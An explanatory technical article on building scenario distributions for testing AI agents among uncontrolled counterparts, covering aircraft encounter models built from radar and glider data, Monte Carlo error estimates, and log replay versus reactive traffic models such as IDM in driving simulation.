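# Generating test scenarios for AI agents that share an environment with uncontrolled agents

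## What a test scenario contains when other agents are present

Scenario-based testing places an AI agent in simulated situations and records how it responds. Many AI agents work among other agents that their developers can't control. For example, an autopilot shares the sky with pilots, a self-driving car shares the road with drivers, and a purchasing assistant deals with sellers and other assistants. A test has to include stand-ins for these other agents, and its result depends on how the stand-ins behave.

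In the last minute before a possible collision, airliners rely on the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which locates nearby aircraft by querying their transponders, radio devices that reply with an identity and an altitude. Gliders and ultralights may not carry transponders. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that a drone with only TCAS could not detect aircraft without them, and examined a camera system for the Global Hawk, a large U.S. Air Force drone. The camera's specified view reached 110 degrees to either side of the nose and 15 degrees above and below the flight path. In simulated turns, a view fixed to the drone's body tilted as the drone banked, and many approaching aircraft went undetected.

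A test of such a drone needs a starting situation and a rule that produces the glider's next move. A fixed list of inputs, such as a few thousand camera images each paired with the correct manoeuvre, would miss the fault in the turns, because the drone's own bank angle determines what the camera records next. It would also leave out the glider pilot, who may see the drone late and dive just as the drone descends. There are too many possibilities to list in advance. If the pilot chooses between climbing, holding level and descending every ten seconds, one minute of flight already allows 3⁶ = 729 paths from a single starting position, without counting turns or variation in what the drone does.

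Aviation engineers were working on this problem by 1984, when MITRE, a U.S. research organisation, built a statistical model of aircraft encounters from the data of 12 radar sites. The model supported the U.S. mandate for TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance system. An EU regulation in effect since August 2022 calls for a minimum set of traffic scenarios in the assessment of automated driving systems (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*, 2023). Researchers on learning agents came to the problem by studying teamwork between agents that have not worked together before. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces that field to papers from 2005 and 2010 and extends it to language models that must solve a task with an unfamiliar partner.

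### The parts of a scenario

The *tested agent* is the AI system the test evaluates, and every other agent in the scene is a *counterpart*. A *behaviour model* chooses a counterpart's actions; it can be a script, a set of rules or a trained model. A *scenario* is a starting situation plus the rules the counterparts follow. A *scenario distribution* gives the probability that a test will draw each scenario. These terms vary by field.

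| Term | Aircraft collision avoidance | Automated driving | Multi-agent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | ownship | ego vehicle, system under test | focal player, controlled agent |
| Counterpart | intruder | background vehicle, actor | background player, co-player, uncontrolled agent |
| Scenario | encounter | concrete scenario | test scenario |
| Scenario distribution | encounter model | logical scenario with probabilities | set of test scenarios |
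| Behaviour model | the part of the encounter model that governs manoeuvres | driver or traffic model | policy, bot |

In one encounter from Kochenderfer and colleagues, an aircraft turns left and climbs from 2,100 to 2,900 feet while another descends through a 270-degree right turn. A little over 200 seconds in, they pass about 100 feet apart vertically and 460 feet horizontally. This is borderline for a near mid-air collision, which is defined as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator runs such encounters with an avoidance system on board and records the outcome.

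Driving researchers distinguish scenarios by level of detail. In the scheme that Schütt and colleagues describe, a functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a vehicle turns right while a bicycle crosses the road." A logical scenario adds parameters such as road width and speed, each with a range or a probability distribution. A concrete scenario fixes every value. Testers can use ranges to find problems, but they need distributions to estimate how often those problems would occur.

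*Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) defines a scenario more strictly, as a quantitative description of the tested vehicle, its surroundings and all relevant events between the first and the last of them. Changing quantities, such as a vehicle's speed, are given as a series of values over time, which works well for a recording. If the other driver can respond to the tested car, that series doesn't exist until the test has run, so the scenario has to contain the rule that will generate it.

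### Non-cooperative, unknown and adversarial counterparts

The word "non-cooperative" can cause confusion because it has unrelated meanings in aviation and game theory. In aviation, a non-cooperative aircraft is one without a working transponder, though its pilot may want to avoid a collision as much as anyone. In game theory, Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, based his theory on the absence of coalitions, with each participant acting independently. Applied more loosely to a single agent, the game-theoretic term means that the agent is not acting for a shared goal. A seller's bot that bargains hard for its owner is non-cooperative in this looser sense, even if it announces its identity and every offer.

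"Unknown" describes only a lack of information about an agent, so an unknown agent may still be cooperative. Ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that must work with strangers, assumes that those strangers mean well. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the assumptions: the agents do not coordinate beforehand, the learning agent has no control over its teammates, and the teammates behave collaboratively. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) extends the problem to several controlled agents and a varying number of uncontrolled ones, such as robots from two companies on the same job.

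An adversarial choice, by contrast, aims at failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that selects disturbances in the environment to make the tested system violate a safety requirement. This adversary is usually a search program that the tester runs, and it need not correspond to anyone in the scene. It may find that a gentle left turn by the glider at the wrong second makes the drone fail, even though the simulated glider pilot is not modelled as hostile. Simulating a hostile agent, such as a fraudster who targets a shopping assistant, requires a behaviour model with a hostile goal built in.

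### The quantity that most tests estimate

A test that reports a single number usually estimates an average. Write π for the tested agent's policy (the rule by which it turns what it perceives into actions), x for a scenario, and f(x, π) for the outcome when that agent meets that scenario. The expected outcome is

J(π) = E[ f(x, π) ], with x drawn from p(x),

where p(x) is the scenario distribution and E stands for the average over it, each scenario counting in proportion to its probability. The outcome can be a score, a travel time or a profit. If f equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, J is the probability of failure, which is the case that Corso and colleagues treat. The same scenario can also end differently on two runs, through sensor noise for instance, so *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) averages over chance events as well as over starting conditions.

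The scenario x includes the counterparts' policies, which the tester holds fixed. A fixed policy can still react to the tested agent. For example, a counterpart car that follows the rule "brake if the gap falls below two seconds" responds to the tested car, but the rule itself doesn't change. Holding policies fixed means that counterparts can't learn during the test and that the tester can't give one tested agent easier counterparts than another.

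The equipment and behaviour of other agents can greatly change the risk in a scenario. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier simulations in which the collision avoidance system TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and by about 62 when both carried it and followed its advice. The assumption that both crews follow the advice is a behaviour model, and real crews have departed from it. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, the pilots of one aircraft obeyed an air traffic controller whose instruction conflicted with their TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided.

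Since nobody can run every scenario, testers sample. *Simple Monte Carlo estimation* draws n scenarios independently from p(x), runs the tested agent in each and averages the outcomes. For a failure probability, as *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) spells out, the estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Another draw would have given a somewhat different count. The *standard error* is the typical size of that accidental difference, and for a failure probability p it equals

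√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With enough failures in the sample, about 95% of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* describes this slow convergence as a general feature of Monte Carlo methods.

Suppose a drone fails in 100 of one million simulated encounters. Its estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 1 in 100,000, so the true rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. Cutting the standard error to a tenth of that would take about 100 million runs, a figure that *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) also works out. A short test can miss the problem entirely, since a drone with this failure rate would get through 10,000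 encounters without a failure about 37% of the time. Katz and colleagues say that estimating a near-collision probability of one in a billion requires billions of encounters.

The standard error measures only the error from random sampling. If p(x) includes too few gliders, ten billion runs will give a very precise estimate for airspace with fewer gliders than the real one.

### Three purposes, three kinds of scenario set

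p(x) must be most accurate when a tester wants to estimate a failure rate, because it then has to match the frequencies of real use. A tester who only wants to find failures can ignore those frequencies and concentrate on scenarios likely to cause failures. Katz and colleagues describe a common manual method, in which engineers vary vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances to create worst cases. They also describe an automated method, adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm searches for the most likely failures. The automated method was first applied to aircraft and has since spread to driving systems and language models. It still needs p(x) to determine which failures are most likely. If a system fails in half of the scenarios that such a search finds, that proportion can't be used to estimate its failure rate in service. A tester can estimate the rate from a biased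 sample by using importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for this.

Comparing agents requires testing every candidate in the same scenarios, preferably with counterparts that none of them met in training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides more than 250 such scenarios. In each, held-out bots take some of the places in a multi-agent game, and the score is the mean return of the agents under evaluation. The designers aimed for a wide variety of incentives and did not try to reproduce the frequencies of any real setting. Rankings can often still hold in a real setting, but if one agent does better among aggressive counterparts and another among timid ones, which agent ranks higher depends on the mix of counterparts.

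### Recorded and reactive counterparts

The easiest way to supply counterparts is *log replay*, in which they repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested agent does. In one recording, for example, a car follows another closely. If the tested agent takes the place of the car in front and brakes earlier than the human driver did, the replayed car drives into it, and the simulator registers a collision that an attentive driver would have prevented. Replay can also make the agent look better than it is. A driver who gave way in the recording gives way again, even if the tested agent hesitates so long that a real driver would have gone ahead.

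In a *closed-loop test*, the tested agent's actions change what happens next, including what reactive counterparts do. Some simulations are only partly closed-loop. In the aviation models for traffic outside air traffic control, Katz and colleagues explain, the two flight paths are sampled independently. The drone's manoeuvre then changes the geometry and the drone's own view, but the intruder follows its sampled path regardless of what the drone does. This is a fair description of two pilots who have not seen each other, but would be a poor one of two cars merging into a lane.

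### Representativeness and coverage

de Gelder and colleagues ask two things of generated scenarios: that they resemble real traffic and that they contain its variety. *Representativeness* is how closely the scenario distribution matches the situations the agent will meet in use, frequencies included. *Coverage* is how much of the range of possible situations the test set contains, regardless of frequency.

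A set of test scenarios can be representative without covering rare encounters, or cover them without being representative. For example, 10,000 encounters drawn at random from an accurate model of aircraft under visual flight rules, whose pilots avoid each other by looking out, will be representative. Most of the aircraft will fly straight and level, below 5,000 feet and slower than 200 knots, as they did when Kochenderfer and colleagues generated a million encounters of this kind. But a type of encounter that occurs once in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

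Another 10,000 encounters could form a grid with every combination of ten turn rates, ten vertical rates, ten speeds and ten altitudes. The grid covers those four quantities well, including extreme combinations that the random draw almost certainly lacks. But it gives a fast turn during a fast climb, which real aircraft very seldom combine, the same weight as level flight, so the share of failures across the grid does not estimate how often failures would occur in the air. Recorded encounters replayed unchanged have the same kind of gaps as the random draw. De Gelder and colleagues observe that they would leave part of the real variety uncovered unless testers gathered unrealistic amounts of data.

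## Building a scenario distribution from recorded encounters

A statistical model can fill some of the gaps that recordings leave. The modeller counts how often each kind of situation occurred and which features went together, and a program then generates new encounters in similar proportions. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built several such models from radar data. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the one for encounters in which both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. The researchers call these encounters correlated because a controller's warning to one or both crews links the two flight paths before any collision avoidance system acts. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009)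 applied the model to a new version of TCAS.

### From radar tracks to encounters

More than 120 radars supplied data from December 2007 to August 2008. About 21 million of the recorded flight hours came from aircraft with a discrete transponder code, which identifies a particular flight to air traffic control. Another 2.9 million came from aircraft using code 1200, shared by U.S. pilots flying under visual flight rules without help from a controller.

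Software first looked for pairs of aircraft within 2.5 nautical miles of each other that would close the remaining distance in 51 seconds or less. A stricter test then imitated TCAS's threat logic. At the lowest altitudes, it required two aircraft to be within 0.35 nautical miles horizontally or on course to come that close within 20 seconds, with a similar condition for altitude. The thresholds grew with height, up to 1.5 nautical miles and 40 seconds. Kochenderfer and colleagues made the test more inclusive than TCAS so that the model would also contain encounters in which an avoidance system might turn a safe pass into a dangerous one.

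| Filtering step | Encounters left |
|---|---|
| Coarse proximity test | 5,156,995 |
| TCAS-like test and checks on track quality | 943,386 |
| Removal of pairs in which both aircraft used code 1200 | 599,794 |
| Removal of special-use airspace (51,984), formation flights (125,003) and parallel runway approaches (10,940) | 411,867 |

The last step discarded almost a third of the remaining encounters, those between aircraft in formation or on parallel approaches. These pilots fly close together on purpose, and including their flights would have filled the model with nearly parallel tracks. Removing them makes sense for estimating the risk of unintended encounters. But the same researchers point out that TCAS often gives needless alerts on parallel approaches, so a tester who wants to know whether a new system does too will need another source of those encounters.

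The surviving tracks still needed cleaning. A radar near an airport detects an aircraft about every 5 seconds and a long-range radar every 10 to 12, while the model works in steps of one second. The software deleted impossible jumps, such as ground speeds above 800 knots, then smoothed each track by replacing each point with a weighted average of its neighbours in time, and interpolated between the points. Transponders report altitude in steps of 100 feet, so altitude needed heavier smoothing than horizontal position. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 seconds for altitude and 5 seconds for horizontal position. A dive that a pilot begins and ends within a few seconds would largely disappear from the data, and a model built on that data will rarely generate one.

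### A Bayesian network for the starting situation

Sixteen variables describe an encounter: the altitude layer, the class of airspace, the horizontal and vertical miss distances, the angle between the two headings, whether the second aircraft passes in front or behind, and five properties of each aircraft (code type, speed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate). The modellers sorted the values of each variable into bins. Vertical rate, for instance, has nine, with boundaries at 400, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 feet per minute for both climb and descent.

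The 411,867 recorded encounters are too few to estimate how often each combination of bins occurs, because the bins allow about 453 billion combinations. Treating the variables as independent would require only 83 probabilities, but it would produce too many aircraft that climb steeply while turning hard.

A Bayesian network lies between these extremes. It consists of a diagram and a set of tables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's table lists separate probabilities for each value of the first, which is then called its parent. The arrows may not form a loop, so the variables can always be put in an order in which parents come first. The probability of a complete encounter is the product of one entry from each table:

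P(x₁, …, x₁₆) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x₁₆ | parents of x₁₆).

To generate an encounter, a program draws the variables in that order, taking each one from the row of its table that matches the values already drawn. Altitude layer has no parents, and airspace class has one, the altitude layer. Classes B, C and D are zones around airports, with B surrounding the busiest. The counts for airspace class are as follows.

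| Altitude layer | Class B | Class C | Class D | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–3,000 ft above ground | 22,504 | 14,720 | 19,628 | 141,108 |
| Up to 10,000 ft | 16,473 | 4,804 | 17 | 150,972 |
| 10,000–18,000 ft | 899 | 12 | 0 | 27,293 |
| 18,000–29,000 ft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7,718 |
| Above 29,000 ft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,719 |

About 48% of encounters fall in the lowest layer, so the program picks that layer with probability 0.48. It then reads the first row, adds 1 to each count and divides:

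P(class B | lowest layer) = (22,504 + 1) / (197,960 + 4) = 0.1137.

Multiplying the two probabilities shows that about 5.5% of generated encounters will take place in class B airspace in the lowest layer, the same share as in the radar data.

Adding 1 to every count amounts to assuming, before looking at the data, that all possible sets of proportions are equally likely. It barely affects a count of 22,504, but it gives an empty cell a small probability instead of zero. This helps when nine months of data happen to have missed something real, though it also gives a probability to events that cannot happen. In one case that does little harm, class B airspace above 29,000 feet gets a probability of 1 in 5,723, although all airspace there is class A, which the table counts under "Other".

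To decide where the arrows go, the modellers scored candidate networks by how probable each one was given the data. This score rises with better fit and falls when the tables have more entries than the data can support. There were too many possible networks to try them all, so they used a heuristic search and allowed each variable at most five parents. The highest-scoring network they found has 41 arrows and 24,751 probabilities. A candidate with 25 arrows and only 1,865 probabilities achieved 89% of that network's improvement in score over a network with no arrows. Five of the 41 arrows run between the two aircraft, linking their code types, speeds, accelerations, turn rates and vertical rates.

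Once the program has a bin, it draws an exact value uniformly from that bin, or uses zero if the bin includes zero. An aircraft climbing at 300 feet per minute is therefore simulated in level flight, although the real one would have gained 200 feet in the 40 seconds before closest approach, twice the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. The uniform draw also affects how many near mid-air collisions a test contains. Most come from a single combination of bins, with a vertical miss distance under 100 feet and a horizontal one under 0.1 nautical miles. The horizontal limit is 500 feet, or 0.082 nautical miles, so the uniform draw puts 82% of that combination's encounters inside the limit, whether or not real encounters are spread evenly.

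### Fifty seconds of flight

A second network, a *dynamic* Bayesian network, generates each aircraft's motion from 40 seconds before closest approach to 10 seconds after it. Its arrows lead from the variables at one second to the variables at the next. Each aircraft's acceleration stays constant throughout the encounter, but its turn rate and vertical rate can change every second. Earlier European models allowed only one turn and one vertical acceleration per encounter.

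An aircraft's next vertical rate depends on its current vertical rate and the altitude layer. Its next turn rate depends on its current turn rate, the layer and the new vertical rate. The tables for these dependencies contain 7,200 probabilities, estimated from about 20 million one-second steps. Adding each aircraft's airspeed as another parent raised the number of probabilities to 43,200 and lowered the score.

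In the lowest layer, the first aircraft was in the level bin for 7,724,900 of the recorded steps and was still there a second later in 7,698,759 of them, or 99.66%. A generated aircraft that starts level therefore has about an 85% chance (0.9966^49) of staying level for the whole encounter.

The next step depends only on the present one, so the model does not track how long a manoeuvre has lasted. A real pilot cleared to 5,000 feet climbs to that altitude and levels off, but a generated pilot is as likely to level off after two seconds of climbing as after forty.

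The added 1 has more effect in these tables. For an aircraft descending faster than 3,000 feet per minute in the lowest layer, the data contain 6,006 steps in which it stayed in that bin, 300 in which it moved to the neighbouring bin and none in which it moved further. With 1 added to all nine cells, about 2% of departures from that bin skip at least one other bin, and a few go straight into a steep climb. The simulator treats the new rate as a target, so the aircraft's dynamics make the change more gradual. The zeros also do not prove that pilots never change rate so abruptly, because 15-second smoothing would have hidden such changes.

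The second network has no arrows from one aircraft to the other. The model can therefore reflect anything a controller did to link the two flight paths only through the starting values and the geometry of closest approach. After those are set, each aircraft moves according to its own tables, regardless of what the other does.

### Making two tracks meet

The networks supply manoeuvres and a miss distance, but no starting positions. Two aircraft that started at random points would almost never pass at the sampled distance, so the program works backwards from the closest approach.

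It puts the first aircraft at the origin, heading north, at that moment. The second aircraft's heading is then β, the sampled angle between their headings. The line between the aircraft must be perpendicular to their relative velocity, since otherwise they would still be getting closer or already be moving apart. Two points at the sampled distance meet this condition, on opposite sides of the first aircraft, and the sampled "front" or "behind" determines which one is the second aircraft's position.

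Suppose both aircraft fly at 200 knots, the second is heading east (β = 90°) and the horizontal miss distance is 0.5 nautical miles. The second aircraft is moving southeast relative to the first, so at closest approach it must be northeast or southwest of the first. "Front" selects the northeast point, 0.35 nautical miles north and 0.35 east.

The program simulates the second aircraft separately, starting at the origin and heading north, until the time of closest approach. Suppose it ends up x₁ to the north and y₁ to the east, after turning through an angle Δ. The program shifts the whole track so that it ends at the origin, rotates it clockwise by θ = β − Δ so that it ends on the right heading, and shifts it again so that it ends at the required point, a to the north and b to the east. The aircraft must therefore start on heading θ at

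north: a − x₁ cos θ + y₁ sin θ
east: b − x₁ sin θ − y₁ cos θ.

In the example, 40 seconds of straight flight cover 2.22 nautical miles, so x₁ = 2.22, y₁ = 0 and θ = 90°. The second aircraft starts 0.35 nautical miles north and 1.87 west of the meeting point and flies east. If its sampled manoeuvres had included a 40-degree right turn, it would have started on a heading of 50 degrees. A vertical shift then gives the two aircraft the sampled difference in altitude. The report's rotation formula repeats a subscript by mistake and, with axes pointing north and east, rotates the track in the wrong direction.

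Aircraft on nearly parallel tracks can already be very close 40 seconds before closest approach, which would not give an avoidance system a fair chance to act. In these cases, the program extends both tracks backwards, without turns, until the aircraft are far enough apart.

### When the tested aircraft differs from the recorded ones

Encounters drawn this way involve two aircraft typical of the recorded traffic. A tester usually wants one of them to be the tested aircraft, with its own speed and climb rate. Overwriting that aircraft's values after generating an encounter spoils the relationships that the network was built to preserve.

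About 3.3% of the recorded encounters took place above 18,000 feet, where pilots may not fly by visual rules. If a program generates encounters and then changes the first aircraft's code to 1200 in each one, 3.3% of its encounters will put a visual-flight aircraft above that altitude. The other aircraft in those encounters will also have the speeds of high-altitude traffic.

An invented case with two speeds shows the size of the distortion. Suppose half of all counterparts are fast, and the first aircraft has the same speed as its counterpart in 80% of encounters. If the tested aircraft is fast, the share of fast counterparts it should meet is

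(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Overwriting the first aircraft's speed doesn't change the second aircraft's speed, so the second aircraft is fast in only half of the encounters. The test then has too many encounters with a slow second aircraft, in which the gap between the two closes at a different rate.

Kochenderfer and colleagues describe three remedies. In *logic sampling*, the program draws complete samples and discards those that don't match the tested aircraft. When the tested aircraft's whole flight path is given, only its speed needs checking, because speed is the only prescribed variable with a parent that isn't prescribed, the counterpart's speed. (In step 7 of the published procedure, the program starts again if the speeds match. This must be a misprint for "don't match".) The method is simple, but in the worst case the number of discarded samples grows exponentially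 with the number of prescribed variables.

*Likelihood weighting* keeps every sample and weights it by the probability of the prescribed value given the other values drawn. In the two-speed case, encounters with fast counterparts get a weight of 0.8 and those with slow ones 0.2, which restores the correct share. The third remedy, *arc reversal*, redraws the network so that the prescribed variables come first and need no correction. Reversing an arrow gives each of its two variables the other's parents, so the tables can become very large. Lincoln Laboratory was using this method for a model specific to the Global Hawk.

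All three remedies estimate which counterparts a recorded aircraft would have met if it had flown like the tested one. Almost every aircraft in the data had a pilot on board, but Kochenderfer and colleagues expect the estimates to hold for a drone if controllers treat it like other aircraft and it responds in the same way. If controllers keep drones further away from other traffic, or a drone takes longer to follow an instruction, the geometry of its encounters will differ, and reweighting the 2008 data cannot show by how much.

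### Aircraft without transponders

Radar detects an aircraft without a transponder only by the echo from its body. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System Version 1.0* (Kochenderfer, Kuchar and colleagues, 2008) explains that these records are poor because clutter and missed detections make it hard to tell which echoes come from a real aircraft. The echo also doesn't identify the aircraft or give its altitude, which is needed to calculate how fast it climbs or descends.

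They therefore built their model from aircraft using code 1200, with one week of data from December 2007 and one from June 2008. They call these encounters uncorrelated because they assume that no controller intervenes and the two aircraft meet by chance. The model covers encounters between two aircraft flying by visual rules, and its code-1200 tracks also stand in for aircraft without transponders, which aviation calls non-cooperative. The argument for this substitution is that code-1200 aircraft are mostly small private ones that fly low and manoeuvre much more than airliners do, as aircraft without transponders also tend to. The researchers also compared code-1200 tracks with echo-only tracks, and concluded that the substitution is suitable for conventional powered aircraft but not for most gliders, ultralights and balloons.

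This comparison can support only part of the inference. Echo-only tracks show how fast an aircraft flies and how sharply it turns, but they lack altitude, so they can't show whether its pilot climbs and descends like the pilots used as stand-ins. (Some military radars measure height, but much less accurately than a transponder reports it.) Vertical movement matters a great deal because the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision is much tighter than the horizontal one. The tracks may also be unrepresentative, since those that analysts can pick out of the clutter probably belong to aircraft that are larger or fly more steadily than the rest.

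The inference is strongest for ordinary light aircraft, and seems reasonable there, because a pilot whose transponder has failed presumably flies much as before, and the same types of aircraft fly with and without transponders. However, the vertical behaviour of these aircraft is inferred by analogy rather than measured.

Later versions of the model use more data of the same kind. *Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System Version 2.0* (Weinert, Harkleroad and colleagues, 2013) used data from 229 radars, with about 2.3 million tracks and more than 295,000 flight hours. It added a variable for geographic region and lengthened the period over which a simulated track stays realistic from about one minute to about five. But it still used no tracks of aircraft without transponders, and relied on the earlier comparison to justify using code-1200 aircraft as a stand-in for them.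 The additional data describe code-1200 aircraft more precisely but don't show whether aircraft without transponders fly the same way.

### Gliders, balloons and the missing proportions

The stand-in fails for the types of aircraft that most often lack a transponder. *Encounter Models for Unconventional Aircraft Version 1.0* (Edwards, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) cites a U.S. government study in which more than 71% of light-sport aircraft, 85% of gliders and 98% of balloons and airships had no transponder. The paper presents nine separate models for gliders, paragliders, powered paragliders, two kinds of hang glider, hot air balloons, weather balloons, airships and skydivers.

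The data came from more than 96,000 tracks recorded by satellite positioning instead of radar. Many glider and paraglider pilots upload flight recordings to websites, often to compete. These recordings include altitude and give a position every 1 to 30 seconds, so in some respects they are better than radar data. However, the pilots chose to submit them, and people who enter competitions may fly differently from people who fly for leisure. Edwards and colleagues assume the tracks are representative because cruising speeds and minimum sink rates match the aircraft's expected performance. Those figures depend mostly on wing design and give little information about when pilots turn or how long they circle in rising air.

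Voluntary uploads also can't show how many gliders are in the air. Without that number, nobody knew in what proportions to mix the nine models, so they remain separate. A tester can estimate how often a drone fails when it meets a glider, but the overall failure rate also depends on how often it meets one. Suppose a drone fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters with light aircraft and in 1 of 500 with gliders. If 1% of its encounters are with gliders, its overall failure rate is about 1.2 in 10,000. If 10% are, the rate is 2.9 in 10,000, and better glider tracks would not narrow that range.

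### Later models

The 2008 and 2009 models describe only the average behaviour in a given layer and class of airspace, with no airports, runways or standard routes. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation*, the online guide to the Lincoln Laboratory models and some related ones, lists several that add such structure. A terminal-area model covers encounters in which one aircraft is taking off or landing in a straight line. One set of networks generates the geometry at closest approach and another generates each aircraft's path to that point, so that the tracks fit both the airfield and each other. A model of air ambulance helicopters is based on 758 flight hours from a single operator in Massachusetts, and the guide warns against using it for any other helicopters.

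Small drones required different methods. For hobby flights, researchers trained a network on flight logs that owners had uploaded to a website. For commercial flights, they generated paths from public maps of what operators use drones to inspect, such as long stretches of infrastructure. The second method needs no recorded flights because it derives behaviour from the flight's purpose, but it depends on the researchers having guessed that purpose correctly. Airspace Encounter Models treats encounters with small drones as uncorrelated because, as of October 2019, no traffic management service for them was in wide use. That assumption will need to be re-examined once such a service starts to issue warnings.

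The European model CREME comes in three variants, one of them for remotely piloted aircraft. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, checked that its encounters were realistic and that the resulting safety measures were close to those from an earlier European model of 2008. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, since both models could share a mistake. CREME also generates encounters between only two aircraft at a time, so it can't be used to test what happens when avoiding one aircraft leads the tested agent towards another.

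In all of these models, a generated flight path describes what an aircraft would do if no avoidance system intervened. A separate behaviour model is needed to describe how a crew reacts to an alert, and the 2008 radar data were of little help in building one because they didn't show which aircraft had received an alert. CAVEAT, a simulator for studying collision avoidance, therefore takes both the flight paths and the settings of the agents in the encounter as inputs. It is easy to vary the flight paths and neglect the agent settings. For example, a validation could run ten million encounters with very diverse geometry but have every simulated pilot make the correct manoeuvre after five seconds. Its results would not apply to a pilot who takes twelve seconds, or who climbs when the system tells him to descend.

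## Simulated counterparts that react to the tested agent

The counterparts in a driving test have to respond to the tested car. Unlike two pilots, who may not have seen each other, drivers watch the cars around them and constantly adjust, braking when the car ahead brakes and making room for cars that merge.

### Where log replay goes wrong

Replay can cause a collision when the tested agent brakes earlier than the recorded car did. Suppose a recording shows two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 20 metres apart. After three seconds the front car brakes at 3 m/s². The driver behind reacts one second later, brakes equally hard and stops 5 metres behind it.

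The tested car now replaces the front car and starts to brake after one second instead of three, perhaps because its software detects a red light sooner. Under log replay, the follower keeps full speed until the fourth second. By then the gap has shrunk to 6.5 metres and the tested car has slowed to 6 m/s. The follower hits it about 0.7 seconds later, travelling 9 m/s faster. A driver with the same one-second reaction time would have stopped 5 metres short again. The collision therefore can't be used to judge the tested car, whose early braking may have been the safer choice.

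*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with a traffic simulator built at Lyft. The same planner, the program that chooses a car's path and speed, was tested in replayed traffic and in traffic that reacted to it. It had 60 rear collisions in replayed traffic and 2 in reactive traffic. Some of the 60 were false alarms of the kind just described, but in others the planner was at fault because it failed to move off at a green light and the replayed car behind drove into it. Reactive cars wait in that situation, so the simulator recorded the fault as "passiveness" instead.

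Passiveness errors rose from 32 in replay to 124 in SimNet, more than the drop in collisions could explain. The planner did not start at junctions when the cars around it were stationary. It had been trained to copy human drivers, and had apparently learned to go when neighbouring cars moved. Replay hid this fault because those cars always moved off as recorded. SimNet's cars also learned by imitation and have the same fault, so some of the 124 cases may be standoffs that a human driver would have ended.

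How much replay distorts the results depends on how far the tested car departs from the recording. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,636 scenes in which the tested car takes a different direction, lane position or speed than in the recording. Replayed cars caused 0.98 collisions with it per scene, but this is not an ordinary rate, because the scenes were chosen for collisions or near misses under replay. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ran a learned planner through difficult scenes that were not selected this way, and found a collision rate of only 1.53% under replay.

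Counterparts that follow a fixed script also fail to adjust to the tested agent. *Scene-Extrapolation* (Zipfl, Schütt and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that merges from an on-ramp at a fixed time. It may cut off one tested car but miss a faster one that has already passed the ramp. *A Survey of Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2024) does credit scripts with repeatability, which helps developers check whether a repair worked.

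### Rule-based followers

The simplest reactive counterpart follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed to the car in front. The usual rule is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets the acceleration at each moment to

a = a_max [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)² ],

where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max b)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in the time gap T, and an extra margin when the car is closing in. The other constants are the maximum acceleration a_max, a comfortable braking rate b and an exponent δ, which controls how acceleration decreases as the car nears the desired speed.

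Suppose IDM takes over the follower in the example one second after the tested car starts to brake. The follower is travelling at 15 m/s and the tested car at 12 m/s, with 18.5 metres between them. Illustrative values are a_max = b = 2 m/s², v₀ = 20 m/s, δ = 4, T = 1 s and s₀ = 2 m. Then

s* = 2 + 15 + (15 × 3) / (2 × 2) = 28.25 m,

a = 2 [ 1 − 0.75⁴ − (28.25 / 18.5)² ] ≈ −3.3 m/s².

With ten updates per second, the follower's speed drops to 14.67 m/s after the first update. As the updates repeat, the follower slows to a stop about 2 metres behind the tested car.

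IDM needs a road map, a path for each car and six constants, but no training data. A tester can change the constants to get timid or pushy drivers. Zipfl and colleagues randomly assign different behaviour models to the cars in one starting scene, then simulate many possible futures from it.

Rule-based traffic is also stable over long runs. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) ran SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, for 60 seconds at a time. SUMO's cars seldom collided or left the road, while the errors of learned simulators grew. SUMO needed fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with up to 10 million in the leading learned models.

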